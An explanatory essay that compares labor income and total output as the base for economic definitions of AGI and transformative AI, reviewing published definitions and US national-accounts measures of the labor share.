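# Labor income or total output as the base for AI capability milestones

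## What does it mean to say AI can do a share of the economy's work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI refer to AI systems that could do most or all of the work people do, or that would change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Neither term has a settled meaning. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, has in mind systems that approach mastery of every kind of cognitive work humans can perform, including tasks that do not exist yet. People who want a definition that is easier to check often set a threshold, usually a share of the economy's work, such as half of all wages or OpenAI's looser "most economically valuable work".

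A share of the economy's work is measured against a total, called the base. Two common bases are labor income and total output. Labor income is the pay and benefits of employees, plus the part of self-employed people's income that is payment for their work. Total output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. In the United States, labor income is 50 to 60 percent of total output, depending on the measure, so the same AI system could do work worth more than half of labor income but well under half of total output.

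### The parts of a milestone

The milestone "AI can do half of all paid work" has three parts. The tasks counted are those AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The threshold is half. The base is paid work, so the denominator is total labor income. Changing any of these parts gives a different milestone.

The count depends on what "can do" means. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) defines a task as exposed to AI if a current system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A person may still have to do the rest, so even if every task in a job met this definition, it would not mean that AI could do the job alone.

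Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, shows that estimates of AI exposure depend heavily on how much of a task AI must be able to do for the task to count. Arnon used ratings of how much of each task AI could complete at high quality: none, under half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. Counting tasks rated 50 percent or higher, Arnon found that 40 percent of US labor income was exposed. The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same ratings but counted only tasks rated 90 percent or higher, with a lower weight on those just short of complete, and arrived at about 20 percent. When Arnon included the under-half tasks at a reduced weight, the figure rose to 48 percent. The estimates therefore range from 20 to 48 percent even with labor income as the base throughout.

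The share also depends on how jobs are weighted. Arnon classed about 42 percent of jobs as exposed on a simple head count. The 40 percent figure comes from weighting each job by its pay and by the portion of it that AI could do. The two figures happen to be close, but they need not be, because exposure in Arnon's data varies with pay. It rises up to roughly the 80th or 90th percentile of pay and then drops sharply among the highest earners.

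### What AI can do and what it has done

A capability milestone is a threshold for what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. An impact milestone is a threshold for AI's effect on the economy, such as a given rise in GDP or fall in employment. AI can reach the two milestones years apart, even if both are set at the same percentage.

In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) measured AI capability as a share of wages. They mapped 151 million US workers and more than 13,000 AI tools onto one list of skills, then added up the wage value of the skills the tools could technically perform. The total was 11.7 percent of all wage value, compared with 2.2 percent for visible adoption in computing and technology. They compare the index to a map of earthquake zones because it shows where the exposure is but not when its effects will occur. The 11.7 percent estimate is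 now a year old and leaves out robots, but it is generous in counting a skill after a single demonstrated use.

How capability turns into impact is easiest to follow with numbers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, to which they attach no probabilities. In the middle scenario:

- AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030.
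- Firms use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks come up, so AI has a part in 12 percent of all task performances (0.30 × 0.40).
- Each of those performances costs about 36 percent less than it would have.
- Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, rises by about 3 percent.
- GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, because the economy also builds up more capital.

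All four figures correctly describe this scenario, but 30 percent measures capability, 12 percent measures use, and 3 and 8 percent measure impact.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that exposure scores are based only on task descriptions and what the technology can do, while whether a worker uses AI depends on the worker's own perceptions, the firm's policies and labor market conditions. Cost also affects use. Arnon assumes, based on earlier research, that firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks, which cuts the 40 percent to just under 10 percent.

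The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses survey data and finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80 percent of occupations, but that at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found only small effects on the labor market and on aggregate productivity. They also think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. More generally, the economy can cross an impact milestone for reasons that have little to do with AI.

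### Who receives the economy's output

Total output usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. It is not the sum of all sales, which counts some products more than once. Suppose a tire plant sells a set of tires for $500 to a car plant, which sells the finished car for $30,000. Sales total $30,500, but that counts the tires twice. GDP avoids this by summing value added, which is a firm's sales minus the inputs it buys from others. The tire plant's value added is $500 (ignoring the rubber it buys) and the car plant's is $29,500, for a total of $30,000, the price the final buyer paid. In 2012, US gross output, which includes the double counting, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *NIPA Handbook*, the official guide to the US national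 accounts.

Value added is also the fund from which firms pay everyone involved in production, so GDP can be split up by type of income or cost. The official accounts have four pieces:

- **Compensation of employees.** This is wages and salaries, plus what employers pay into pensions, insurance and social insurance.
- **Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies.** Sales taxes, customs duties and local property taxes belong here. Income taxes do not, because workers and owners pay those out of income that the accounts already include elsewhere.
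- **Depreciation.** The accounts call it consumption of fixed capital: the value that buildings, equipment and software lose in a year through wear, obsolescence and ordinary accidents.
- **Net operating surplus.** This is what enterprises earn from production before they pay interest, or rent on land and other natural resources.

These categories do not correspond exactly to labor, capital and land. The surplus includes the earnings of the self-employed, though a plumber who owns a van and some tools earns most of that income by working. To measure labor income, statisticians have to separate out the part earned by working. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* does this by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

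The surplus also includes land rent, the return to land and other natural resources that nobody can produce. The accounts combine it with capital income, which is what owners of machines, buildings, software and firms receive, including profit. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019) distinguishes produced assets, which come out of a production process, from nonproduced ones such as mineral deposits and wild forests. But the bureau does not estimate the stock of nonproduced assets, so anyone who wants a figure for land rent has to find one elsewhere or calculate it.

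So only part of the GDP that does not go to labor is capital income. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* criticizes press coverage of the labor share for overlooking this, and puts capital's share at 17 to 24 percent of gross income.

Some of GDP involves no work in the period when it is counted. The clearest example is owner-occupied housing, for which the national accounts include the rent that homeowners could have charged a tenant. But the accounts leave out unpaid housework and care of family members, so neither labor income nor total output covers this work.

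National income is what a country's residents earn, minus depreciation. GDP includes depreciation and covers production within the country's borders, whoever earns the income. A Japanese carmaker's profits from a plant in Ohio therefore count toward US GDP but not US national income. The labor share is labor income divided by a total such as GDP or national income. The total has to be stated because depreciation is large, and excluding it raises labor's percentage even when pay is unchanged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests excluding depreciation when asking how far workers share in what is available to consume, and including it when asking whether pay keeps up with productivity.

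### Production as a set of tasks

GDP is a sum of money, while AI does tasks, so a milestone needs a way to convert between them. Economists do this by treating production as a long list of tasks and giving each a weight.

In the version Korinek and colleagues use, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. Each time the task is done, either labor or capital does it, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. If a review costs $200 with a lawyer and $120 with software that works alone, the firm uses the software. AI counts as capital when it takes over a task entirely, but if it only helps a lawyer work faster, the task still counts as done by labor.

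The task weight is the share of spending that goes to the task. For task *i*:

*s*ᵢ = spending on task *i* ÷ total output

The weights of all tasks add up to 1. The weights of the tasks that people do add up to the labor share, *s*_L, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.60, a conventional figure for the United States. They then measure how much of the economy AI can affect with a second weight:

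*m*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ÷ *s*_L

A task's *m* is its share of payments to labor. If labor income is 60 percent of output, a task that takes 0.6 percent of all spending in a year has an *m* of 1 percent that year. The first figure uses output as its base, and the second uses labor income. The 30 percent of "the economy's tasks" in the middle scenario is a sum of *m*'s, so it is a share of labor income.

The remaining weight, 0.40 in their model, belongs to tasks that capital already does. A pipeline moves gas, a warehouse keeps goods dry, and an apartment block provides shelter. These tasks have no workers for AI to replace, though people built the pipelines and buildings and maintain them.

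Spending on tasks changes as prices change, so the weights must be tied to a date. Korinek and colleagues use 2024, which they describe as the last year before the use of large language models spread. Weights fixed at a chosen year are called base-year weights. The alternative is current weights, which are recalculated as spending changes.

### A toy economy

A made-up economy helps to keep the two bases apart. Its output is 100, and three groups receive it:

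| Income | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor income | 60 | Employees and the self-employed, for their work |
| Produced capital | 32 | Owners of machines, buildings, software and firms |
| Land | 8 | Owners of land and natural resources |
| Total output | 100 | |

The numbers are illustrative. The 60 is close to the conventional labor share, but the other 40 is split for convenience. The example has no taxes on production and no transactions with other countries, and the 32 includes the cost of replacing capital as it wears out. Land has its own line because no one can make more of it, which matters once machines can do most other things. Korinek expects that transformative AI would make human-level intelligence reproducible, much as factories are now, while land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become relatively more valuable.

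Suppose an AI can do half of all paid work, with tasks weighted by what they pay. The tasks it can do account for 30 of the 60 that goes to labor, which is 50 percent of labor income and 30 percent of output. If the milestone was "half of the economy's work", two readers who agree on every fact about the AI will disagree about whether it has reached the milestone. A reader using labor income will say that it has, and a reader using output will say that it has 20 points to go.

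Published estimates also switch between the two bases. Arnon finds that 40 percent of labor income is exposed to AI, assumes, following Acemoglu, that the exposed share of GDP is the same, and reports as the headline result that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of current GDP. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of forecasts, has a row for the "GDP share of exposed tasks" that lists Acemoglu's 20 percent beside 20, 30 and 50 percent of labor income from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. The comparison labels the difference, which doesn't distort the productivity forecasts because every formula on the page later multiplies by a labor share. But the difference matters to anyone who uses the exposed share by itself as a milestone. In the toy economy, 40 percent of labor income is 24 percent of output, unless the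 desks, computers and offices that the exposed workers use count as part of their work.

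## Which definitions of advanced AI count wages, and which count output?

Most definitions of advanced AI that set an economic threshold base it on human work, either by counting jobs or tasks or by weighting them by pay. None of the best-known definitions clearly defines its threshold as a share of total output. Several don't specify a base.

### Karnofsky's majority of jobs or wages

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, meant by "transformative AI". He gave a loose definition and a more detailed one. Under the loose definition, transformative AI brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed one, AI can qualify by any of three routes:

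- Jobs and wages: AI can do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages". It must do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Science: AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of a transition on the same historic scale.
- AI-centric technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

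Only the first route uses labor as its base, and its "and/or" wording covers two measures, the number of full-time jobs and total wages. These shares can differ widely because pay varies so much around the world. In a group of ten full-time workers, for example, three might work in offices for $60,000 a year each and seven on farms for $10,000 each. An AI that can do only the office work would cover 30 percent of the jobs but 72 percent of the wages ($180,000 out of $250,000). An AI that can do only the farm work would cover 70 percent of the jobs but 28 percent of the wages. Both AIs would qualify under "or", but neither would under "and".

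Read literally, "wages" is also narrower than labor income, because it leaves out benefits and the earnings of self-employed people, including many of the world's farmers and shopkeepers. Karnofsky may not have intended this exclusion, since he called the definition "far from precise". But his requirement that AI work "unaided" is much stricter than the exposure measures that count a task once AI halves the time it takes.

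The other two routes have no labor base because Karnofsky wanted to include AI with a narrower range of abilities than people have. A system that proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while doing work that earns a tiny share of the world's wages. These routes also mix capability with impact. On the science route, AI only has to be able to do the research alone, even if people help. But the resulting technology must become "widely credited" with driving a historic transition, which nobody could confirm until much later.

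The loose definition has no base or percentage. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the loose one, but that neither strictly implies the other. For example, if governments banned an AI that could do most of the world's paid work, it would meet the detailed definition without transforming anything. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who came across the loose definition underestimated the change it describes. To show the scale of that change, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history.

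*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed reserving "transformative" for AI with smaller effects, comparable to those of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and calling AI on the scale of the industrial revolution "radically transformative". Neither definition is based on wages or output.

### OpenAI's "most economically valuable work"

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has no stated base, date or cost. "Most" has to be most of something, and there are at least three candidates:

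- Most kinds of work. Each task or occupation counts once, whatever it pays.
- The work that earns most of labor income. In the toy economy, where labor receives 60 out of 100, AI would have to outperform people at work that earns more than 30.
- The work that accounts for most of total output. AI would have to outperform people at work worth more than 50 out of 100. If only tasks that people do can count, that is over five-sixths of all paid work.

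Labor income seems to fit the wording best. "Outperform humans" implies a comparison with people, which makes little sense for tasks that people do not do, such as carrying gas between states. The output reading also fails at high thresholds. Some readers take "most" to mean nearly all. If that means 90 percent of output, an AI that could do every job in the toy economy would still fall 30 points short.

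The charter's phrase "economically valuable" gives some support to the output reading, because it refers to value rather than pay. Workers often help to produce far more than they earn. But part of that extra value comes from the machines and buildings they use, so this reading depends on whether AI is credited with their contribution too.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, that OpenAI's charter leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. They adopt a similar definition but ask only for work "at or above human level", whereas OpenAI's requires AI to outperform people.

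*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time as matters the charter leaves open. Cost is perhaps the most important of these in practice. Few firms would replace a lawyer with an AI that outperformed every lawyer on the quality of legal briefs but cost ten times as much.

Stating a percentage does not settle the base either. Gruetzemacher had earlier defined transformative AI using 50 percent of "economically useful work", but it is equally unclear whether that means labor income or total output. OpenAI's other statements do not clarify the base. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which has no economic content. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

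### Davidson's 20 percent of cognitive tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) forecasts how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, "weighted by 2020 economic value", to 100 percent. Davidson calls the 20 percent fairly arbitrary. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could produce 5 percent, and that by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy.

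He defines his other terms with more care than Karnofsky or OpenAI:

- AI can "readily" do a task if organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes, and could make them within a year if they made this a priority.
- A cognitive task is any part of the work that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. Even a plumber's job therefore includes some, such as making sense of what the plumber sees.
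- To "perform" a task, AI needs only the ability. To "automate" it, there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

The base is harder to identify because Davidson's documents describe the weights differently. His main report weights tasks by economic value in 2020. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of his model, weights them by "their share of output in 2020". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about an earlier draft, uses economic value in 2022.

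The word "output" makes no difference if it describes only the weights. Suppose cognitive tasks receive 45 of the toy economy's 100, and AI could automate tasks that receive 9. Those tasks are 9 percent of output, and all cognitive tasks are 45 percent, so AI's share is 20 percent. As shares of labor income the figures are 15 and 75 percent, and AI's share is again 20 percent. In the notation for task weights, where *s* is a task's share of output and *m* its share of labor income:

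Σ*s*ᵢ (tasks AI could automate) ÷ Σ*s*ᵢ (all cognitive tasks) = Σ*m*ᵢ (tasks AI could automate) ÷ Σ*m*ᵢ (all cognitive tasks)

Each *m* is an *s* divided by the same labor share, so the labor share cancels.

The word does make a difference if someone takes the milestone to be 20 percent of output, because AI would then have to do work worth 20 in the toy economy instead of 9. Davidson is unlikely to have meant this, because his scale runs to 100 percent, and an AI that did every cognitive task in the toy economy would account for only 45 percent of output. In a footnote, he values the 20 percent at a fifth of all labor pay, which is roughly half of world GDP. This third base would put the threshold at 12 in the toy economy. Davidson notes that his estimate is a bit high because many tasks are partly physical.

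So the base is labor pay, though it is unclear whether pay for physical work belongs in it. The milestone also clearly concerns capability. In the post, Davidson guessed that AI's abilities would take about 3 years to go from 20 to 100 percent. He expected actual use to take about 10 years to go from 20 to over 95 percent of economic tasks, if developers could keep the AI aligned with human aims.

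### Full replacement of human labor

In 2022, the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its forecasts about AI. To explain what the fund meant by AGI, Beckstead, who worked there, asked contestants to imagine a world where cheap AI is "fully substitutable for human labor", meaning that for any job a person can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less.

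Under the fund's definition, AI counts as AGI if it powers a transformation as profound as the one that full replacement of labor would bring, "in economic terms or otherwise". Full replacement only indicates how large the impact must be, and AI can qualify without achieving it. AI that could not replace people at giving emotional support might still qualify, for example. AI that caused human extinction would qualify automatically, even though that impact might not show up as GDP growth.

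The milestone "every job" has an advantage over "most jobs" because it doesn't require a choice of how to weight jobs. An AI that can do every job can do 100 percent of human work, whether one counts jobs or pay.

Cost matters more at this threshold because "every job" includes the worst-paid ones. A program that costs $25 an hour passes the Future Fund's test even in a job that pays $8 an hour, where no employer would switch to save money. Karnofsky's condition rules out such cases by requiring a cost similar to that of employing people.

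The economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI without a price limit in his 2025 growth model. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarizes the model, AGI can do any human task given enough computing power, and labor's share of GDP approaches zero as computing expands. The paper then adjusts the model because seeing, moving and handling objects may take several orders of magnitude more computation than reasoning. If so, AI could meet Restrepo's definition long before it could do physical jobs at a competitive price.

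In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the Future Fund's contest and redefined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. The word "strategically" widens the definition beyond the market. Planning a military campaign, for example, can be worth far more than the planners' salaries, and both labor income and GDP would underweight it.

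### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Newer definitions mostly keep human work as the base, but few assign weights to tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and a remark by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that people often see AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. Neither mentions money, so read literally, they count each task once. Whether AI can do "most" tasks then depends on how finely someone divides up the work. Splitting bookkeeping into ten tasks instead of one makes it count ten times as much.

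Weighting jobs by money solves that problem. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, does this in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). He describes an "economic Turing test", in which an employer takes on an agent for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, AI has passed the test for that job. Mann would call AI transformative once it passes for about "50% of money-weighted jobs".

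Mann does not specify which money he means, but a job's pay is the obvious choice, which makes labor income the base. He gives no base year, although he compares the set of jobs to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Because the unit is a whole job, the test is stricter than one that counts tasks. An AI that could do half the tasks in every job might not get hired for any of them. Mann thinks the exact threshold matters little.

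Forecasters tend to count occupations or roles. Sarma and colleagues cite an older definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. A newer threshold, which Aguilera Briones describes as common in forecasting and risk work, is the ability to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. AI could meet this threshold even if firms didn't adopt it, but Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could tell what is feasible without deploying the AI.

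Small differences in wording can move forecasts by decades, even when the threshold is all tasks or all labor. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor, although an AI that outperforms people at every task would seem able to automate all labor. Both questions were about all human work, so a different base cannot explain the 69-year gap.

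Some economic models measure AI's capability and its use against the same base. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), which draws on Marxist economics, tracks the share of labor tasks that AGI could perform and the share that firms have replaced, after allowing for cost, profitability and obstacles to adoption.

In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The scenario measures AI use, and its base is again labor pay, but only in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It excludes a construction worker's job entirely, whereas Davidson would count the mental part. Two forecasts about "half of cognitive work" can therefore refer to quite different amounts of labor income.

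The table classifies the main definitions. "Not named" means the definition needs a base but does not state one, and "none" means it uses no base.

| Definition | What it counts | Threshold | Base | Base year | Capability or impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, loose | A historic transition | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | None | None | Impact |
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Tasks AI can do unaided | Most jobs and/or over 50% of wages | Full-time jobs; world wages | 2016 | Capability |
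| Karnofsky, science | Scientists' work on a new technology | All of it, and the technology drives a historic transition | None | None | Both |
| Karnofsky, AI-centric technology | Surveillance, weapons and similar | Main driver of a historic transition | None | None | Mainly impact |
| OpenAI charter | Economically valuable work | "Most" | Not named; labor income fits best | None | Capability |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks | 20%, then 100% | In effect, labor pay | 2020 (2022 in the post) | Capability |
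| Future Fund (Beckstead) | A transformation | As profound as full replacement of labor would bring | None | None | Impact |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Economically and strategically valuable tasks | "Nearly all" | Not named | None | Capability |
| Restrepo, in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Human tasks, given enough computing | All | Human tasks | None | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, in *Pathways to AGI* | Cognitive tasks | "Most" | Not named; literally, the number of tasks | None | Capability |
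| Mann, in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | Whole jobs | About 50% | Probably labor income | None | Capability |
| Sarma and colleagues | Economically valuable work | "Most" | Not named | None | Capability |
| Forecasters' threshold, in Aguilera Briones | Economic roles | Over 90% | Number of roles | 2025 | Capability |
| *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* | Labor tasks | Near-complete replacement | Labor tasks | None | Both, separately |

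## How large is labor income in the United States?

In the third quarter of 2026, US employers paid wages, salaries and benefits at a rate of about $16.5 trillion a year, just under half of the economy's total income. Adding a reasonable estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work brings labor income to about $17.6 trillion, or 53 percent. Other common figures range from 50 to over 60 percent. Most of the spread comes from the choice of denominator, and the rest from judgments about which income counts as pay for work.

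### Why the official figures differ

The lowest common measure of labor's share divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income (GDI), the sum of the incomes people earn and the costs firms incur in production. This ratio was 49.6 percent in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). In theory GDI equals GDP, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates them from different data, so the two figures differ slightly. At the end of 2025, GDP was $31.4 trillion (Ball State University Center for Business and Economic Research, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026) and GDI was $31.2 trillion (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Income*, 2026). With a gap of that size, dividing by GDP instead of GDI changes the labor share by less than half a percentage point.

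The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a higher figure for labor's share of the output of nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of 52.9 percent for the second quarter, and its *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the revised estimate of 52.8 percent. The measure excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, and therefore the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. It includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working, whereas the 49.6 percent covers employees only.

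News coverage often calls the nonfarm business figure a share of "national income", as in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). But national income excludes depreciation, and employee pay alone is about 59 percent of that smaller total.

Many economic models, including that of Korinek and colleagues, use an assumed labor share of 60 percent rather than a measured one. That is close to employee pay as a share of national income, and to the low end of the labor share in the nonfarm business sector in the decades after the Second World War, but it is high as a share of today's GDP.

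### The ratios in one table

The table uses annual rates for the third quarter of 2026. Only two of the dollar amounts are direct readings of the official data: employee compensation of $16.49 trillion, from TrendForce's *United States* (2026), which republishes it, and self-employed income of $2.15 trillion, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Proprietors' Income* (2026). The rest are estimates:

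- GDI is $16.49 trillion divided by 0.496, or about $33.2 trillion.
- National income was 83.5 percent of GDI in the first quarter, when it stood at $26.4 trillion in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National Income* (2026). The same ratio gives about $27.8 trillion for the third quarter.
- Factor income is national income without taxes on production and a few similar items. It was 90.6 percent of national income a year earlier, which gives about $25.1 trillion.
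- Wages and salaries were 82 percent of compensation a year earlier, in the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income*.
- Nonfarm business output is 76 percent of $33.2 trillion, and labor's part of it is the second-quarter share of 52.8 percent.

| Numerator | Denominator | Share | Half of the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries only, $13.6 trillion | GDI, $33.2 trillion | 41% | $6.8 trillion |
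| Employee compensation, $16.5 trillion | GDI, $33.2 trillion | 49.6% | $8.2 trillion |
| Compensation plus part of self-employed income, $17.6 trillion | GDI, $33.2 trillion | 53% | $8.8 trillion |
| Compensation plus all self-employed income, $18.6 trillion | GDI, $33.2 trillion | 56% | $9.3 trillion |
| Employee compensation, $16.5 trillion | National income, $27.8 trillion | 59% | $8.2 trillion |
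| Employee compensation, $16.5 trillion | Factor income, $25.1 trillion | 66% | $8.2 trillion |
| Nonfarm business labor income, $13.3 trillion | Nonfarm business output, $25.3 trillion | 52.8% | $6.7 trillion |
| Labor income as models assume it, $19.9 trillion | GDI, $33.2 trillion | 60% | $10.0 trillion |

The official amounts change as better data come in. At the end of September, the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026) listed second-quarter compensation of $16.35 trillion. The figures in TrendForce imply about $16.23 trillion, roughly $120 billion less. Third-quarter compensation was about $130 billion short of half of GDI, so an upward revision of similar size would nearly bring it back to 50 percent. The finding that workers now receive "less than half" is therefore less secure than the finding that their share is falling.

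### Self-employed income

Proprietors' income, which is what sole owners and partners in unincorporated businesses earn, is about 6.5 percent of GDI. It mixes pay for work with a return on tools, premises and land. The true labor share is therefore somewhere between 49.6 percent, which leaves out proprietors' income, and 56 percent, which counts all of it as labor income.

One simple way to divide it is to assume that self-employed income splits between work and everything else in the same proportions as the rest of the economy's income:

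labor share = compensation ÷ (GDI − self-employed income) = 16.49 ÷ (33.24 − 2.15) = 53 percent

This treats about $1.1 trillion of the $2.15 trillion as labor income. That share is probably too low for a freelance translator who owns a laptop and too high for a farmer with 2,000 acres and three combines.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead applies employees' average hourly pay to the hours of the self-employed, whatever they actually earned. Suppose that pay is $40 an hour. A café owner who works 2,500 hours a year would have labor income of $100,000. If the café made only $60,000, the method would count her capital income as minus $40,000. A consulting partner who works the same hours and makes $500,000 would also have labor income of $100,000, and the other $400,000 would count as capital income. So the method overstates labor income where the self-employed earn less per hour than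 employees, and understates it where they earn more. The quarterly figures also count no labor income for unpaid family workers, which lowers the labor share a little.

Self-employment matters even more in comparisons over long periods. If employee compensation is below half of GDI in 2026, it will be the first such year since 1929, when the share was 49.5 percent according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). But far more Americans ran their own farms and shops in 1929, and compensation excludes their earnings. Labor income, including what self-employed people earned from their work, was a considerably larger share of GDI then than it is now.

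### Depreciation and taxes on production

Depreciation affects labor's share of income more than any other item. In the third quarter of 2025, the income of US residents before subtracting depreciation was $30.7 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross national income* (2026). Depreciation was $5.1 trillion, about a sixth of that, which left national income of $25.6 trillion. Employee pay was 51 percent of income before depreciation and 61.5 percent of national income.

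Workers don't earn any more because of the 10-point difference between labor's share of GDP and its share of national income. That difference can grow over time. Servers and software lose their value within a few years, while an office building lasts for decades, so an economy that shifts its investment toward computing will have more depreciation. Labor's share of GDP could then fall while its share of national income stayed the same.

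Taxes on production and imports also lower employee pay's share of GDP and national income. When a customer pays $108 for a pair of shoes and $8 of that is sales tax, neither the shop's staff nor its owner receives the $8, but GDP and national income both include it. Factor income leaves out such taxes and a few similar items. It was $23.2 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net national factor income* (2026), or about $2.4 trillion less than national income. Employee pay was 61.5 percent of national income but 68 percent of factor income. The share of factor income is the one to use when asking how workers and owners divide what they receive.

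### Government and housing

Governments rarely sell what they produce, so statisticians value public services such as schooling and policing at what they cost to provide. The accounts record no profit on these services, and nearly all of their cost, excluding depreciation, is pay. Government therefore raises the labor share of the whole economy. It accounted for $2.6 trillion of national income in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income without capital consumption adjustment* (2026). If all of that was pay, subtracting it from both employees' pay and national income would lower employees' share from 61.5 to 57 percent.

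Housing has the opposite effect because a homeowner's imputed rent adds to output but involves almost no paid work. The Federal Reserve lists rental income of $1.1 trillion, which includes the earnings of individual landlords and the imputed rent of homeowners after expenses. Removing it from the denominator would raise employees' share from 61.5 to 64 percent. Excluding both government and rental income gives a share of 60 percent, so the two exclusions largely cancel out.

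This helps explain why the nonfarm business figure of 52.8 percent is so close to the 53 percent for the whole economy, although the first covers $13 trillion of labor income and the second nearly $18 trillion. The similarity is partly a coincidence, and the difference in coverage matters for AI milestones. A threshold based on nonfarm business would exclude public school teachers, soldiers, and nurses at nonprofit hospitals, so an AI that could do all of their work and nothing else would score zero.

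### Stock-based pay and owners who take profit

Companies pay many of their best-paid employees partly in shares. The national accounts count most of this pay as compensation, valued on the day the shares vest or the employee exercises ordinary stock options. If a company grants an engineer shares worth $100,000 and they are worth $300,000 when they vest, the accounts record $300,000 of compensation. If the engineer keeps the shares and they then double in value, the further gain appears in neither labor income nor GDP, because it comes from a change in an asset's price, not from production.

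Stock-based pay can raise or lower the measured labor share. A rising stock market raises recorded compensation, because shares are worth more when they vest. But some options with favorable tax treatment are never recorded as pay, and a founder may work for years on a token salary in the hope of a capital gain. The accounts do not list stock-based pay separately, so its net effect is hard to estimate.

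The accounts more clearly understate labor income for people who manage companies they own. A dentist's incorporated practice might bring in $300,000 after expenses, of which she takes $120,000 as salary and $180,000 as profit, partly because payroll taxes apply only to the salary. Most of the $180,000 pays for her work treating patients, but the accounts record it as corporate profits. Because her business is a corporation, the money does not count as proprietors' income either, so even the 56 percent in the table excludes it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' hourly method also excludes it, because that method treats incorporated owners as employees.

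Counting owners' pay as profit lowers the measured labor share. Every $100 billion reclassified from profit to pay would add 0.3 percentage points to labor's share of GDI. Corporate profits were a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If a tenth of those profits were pay for owners' work, the labor share would be 1.5 points higher.

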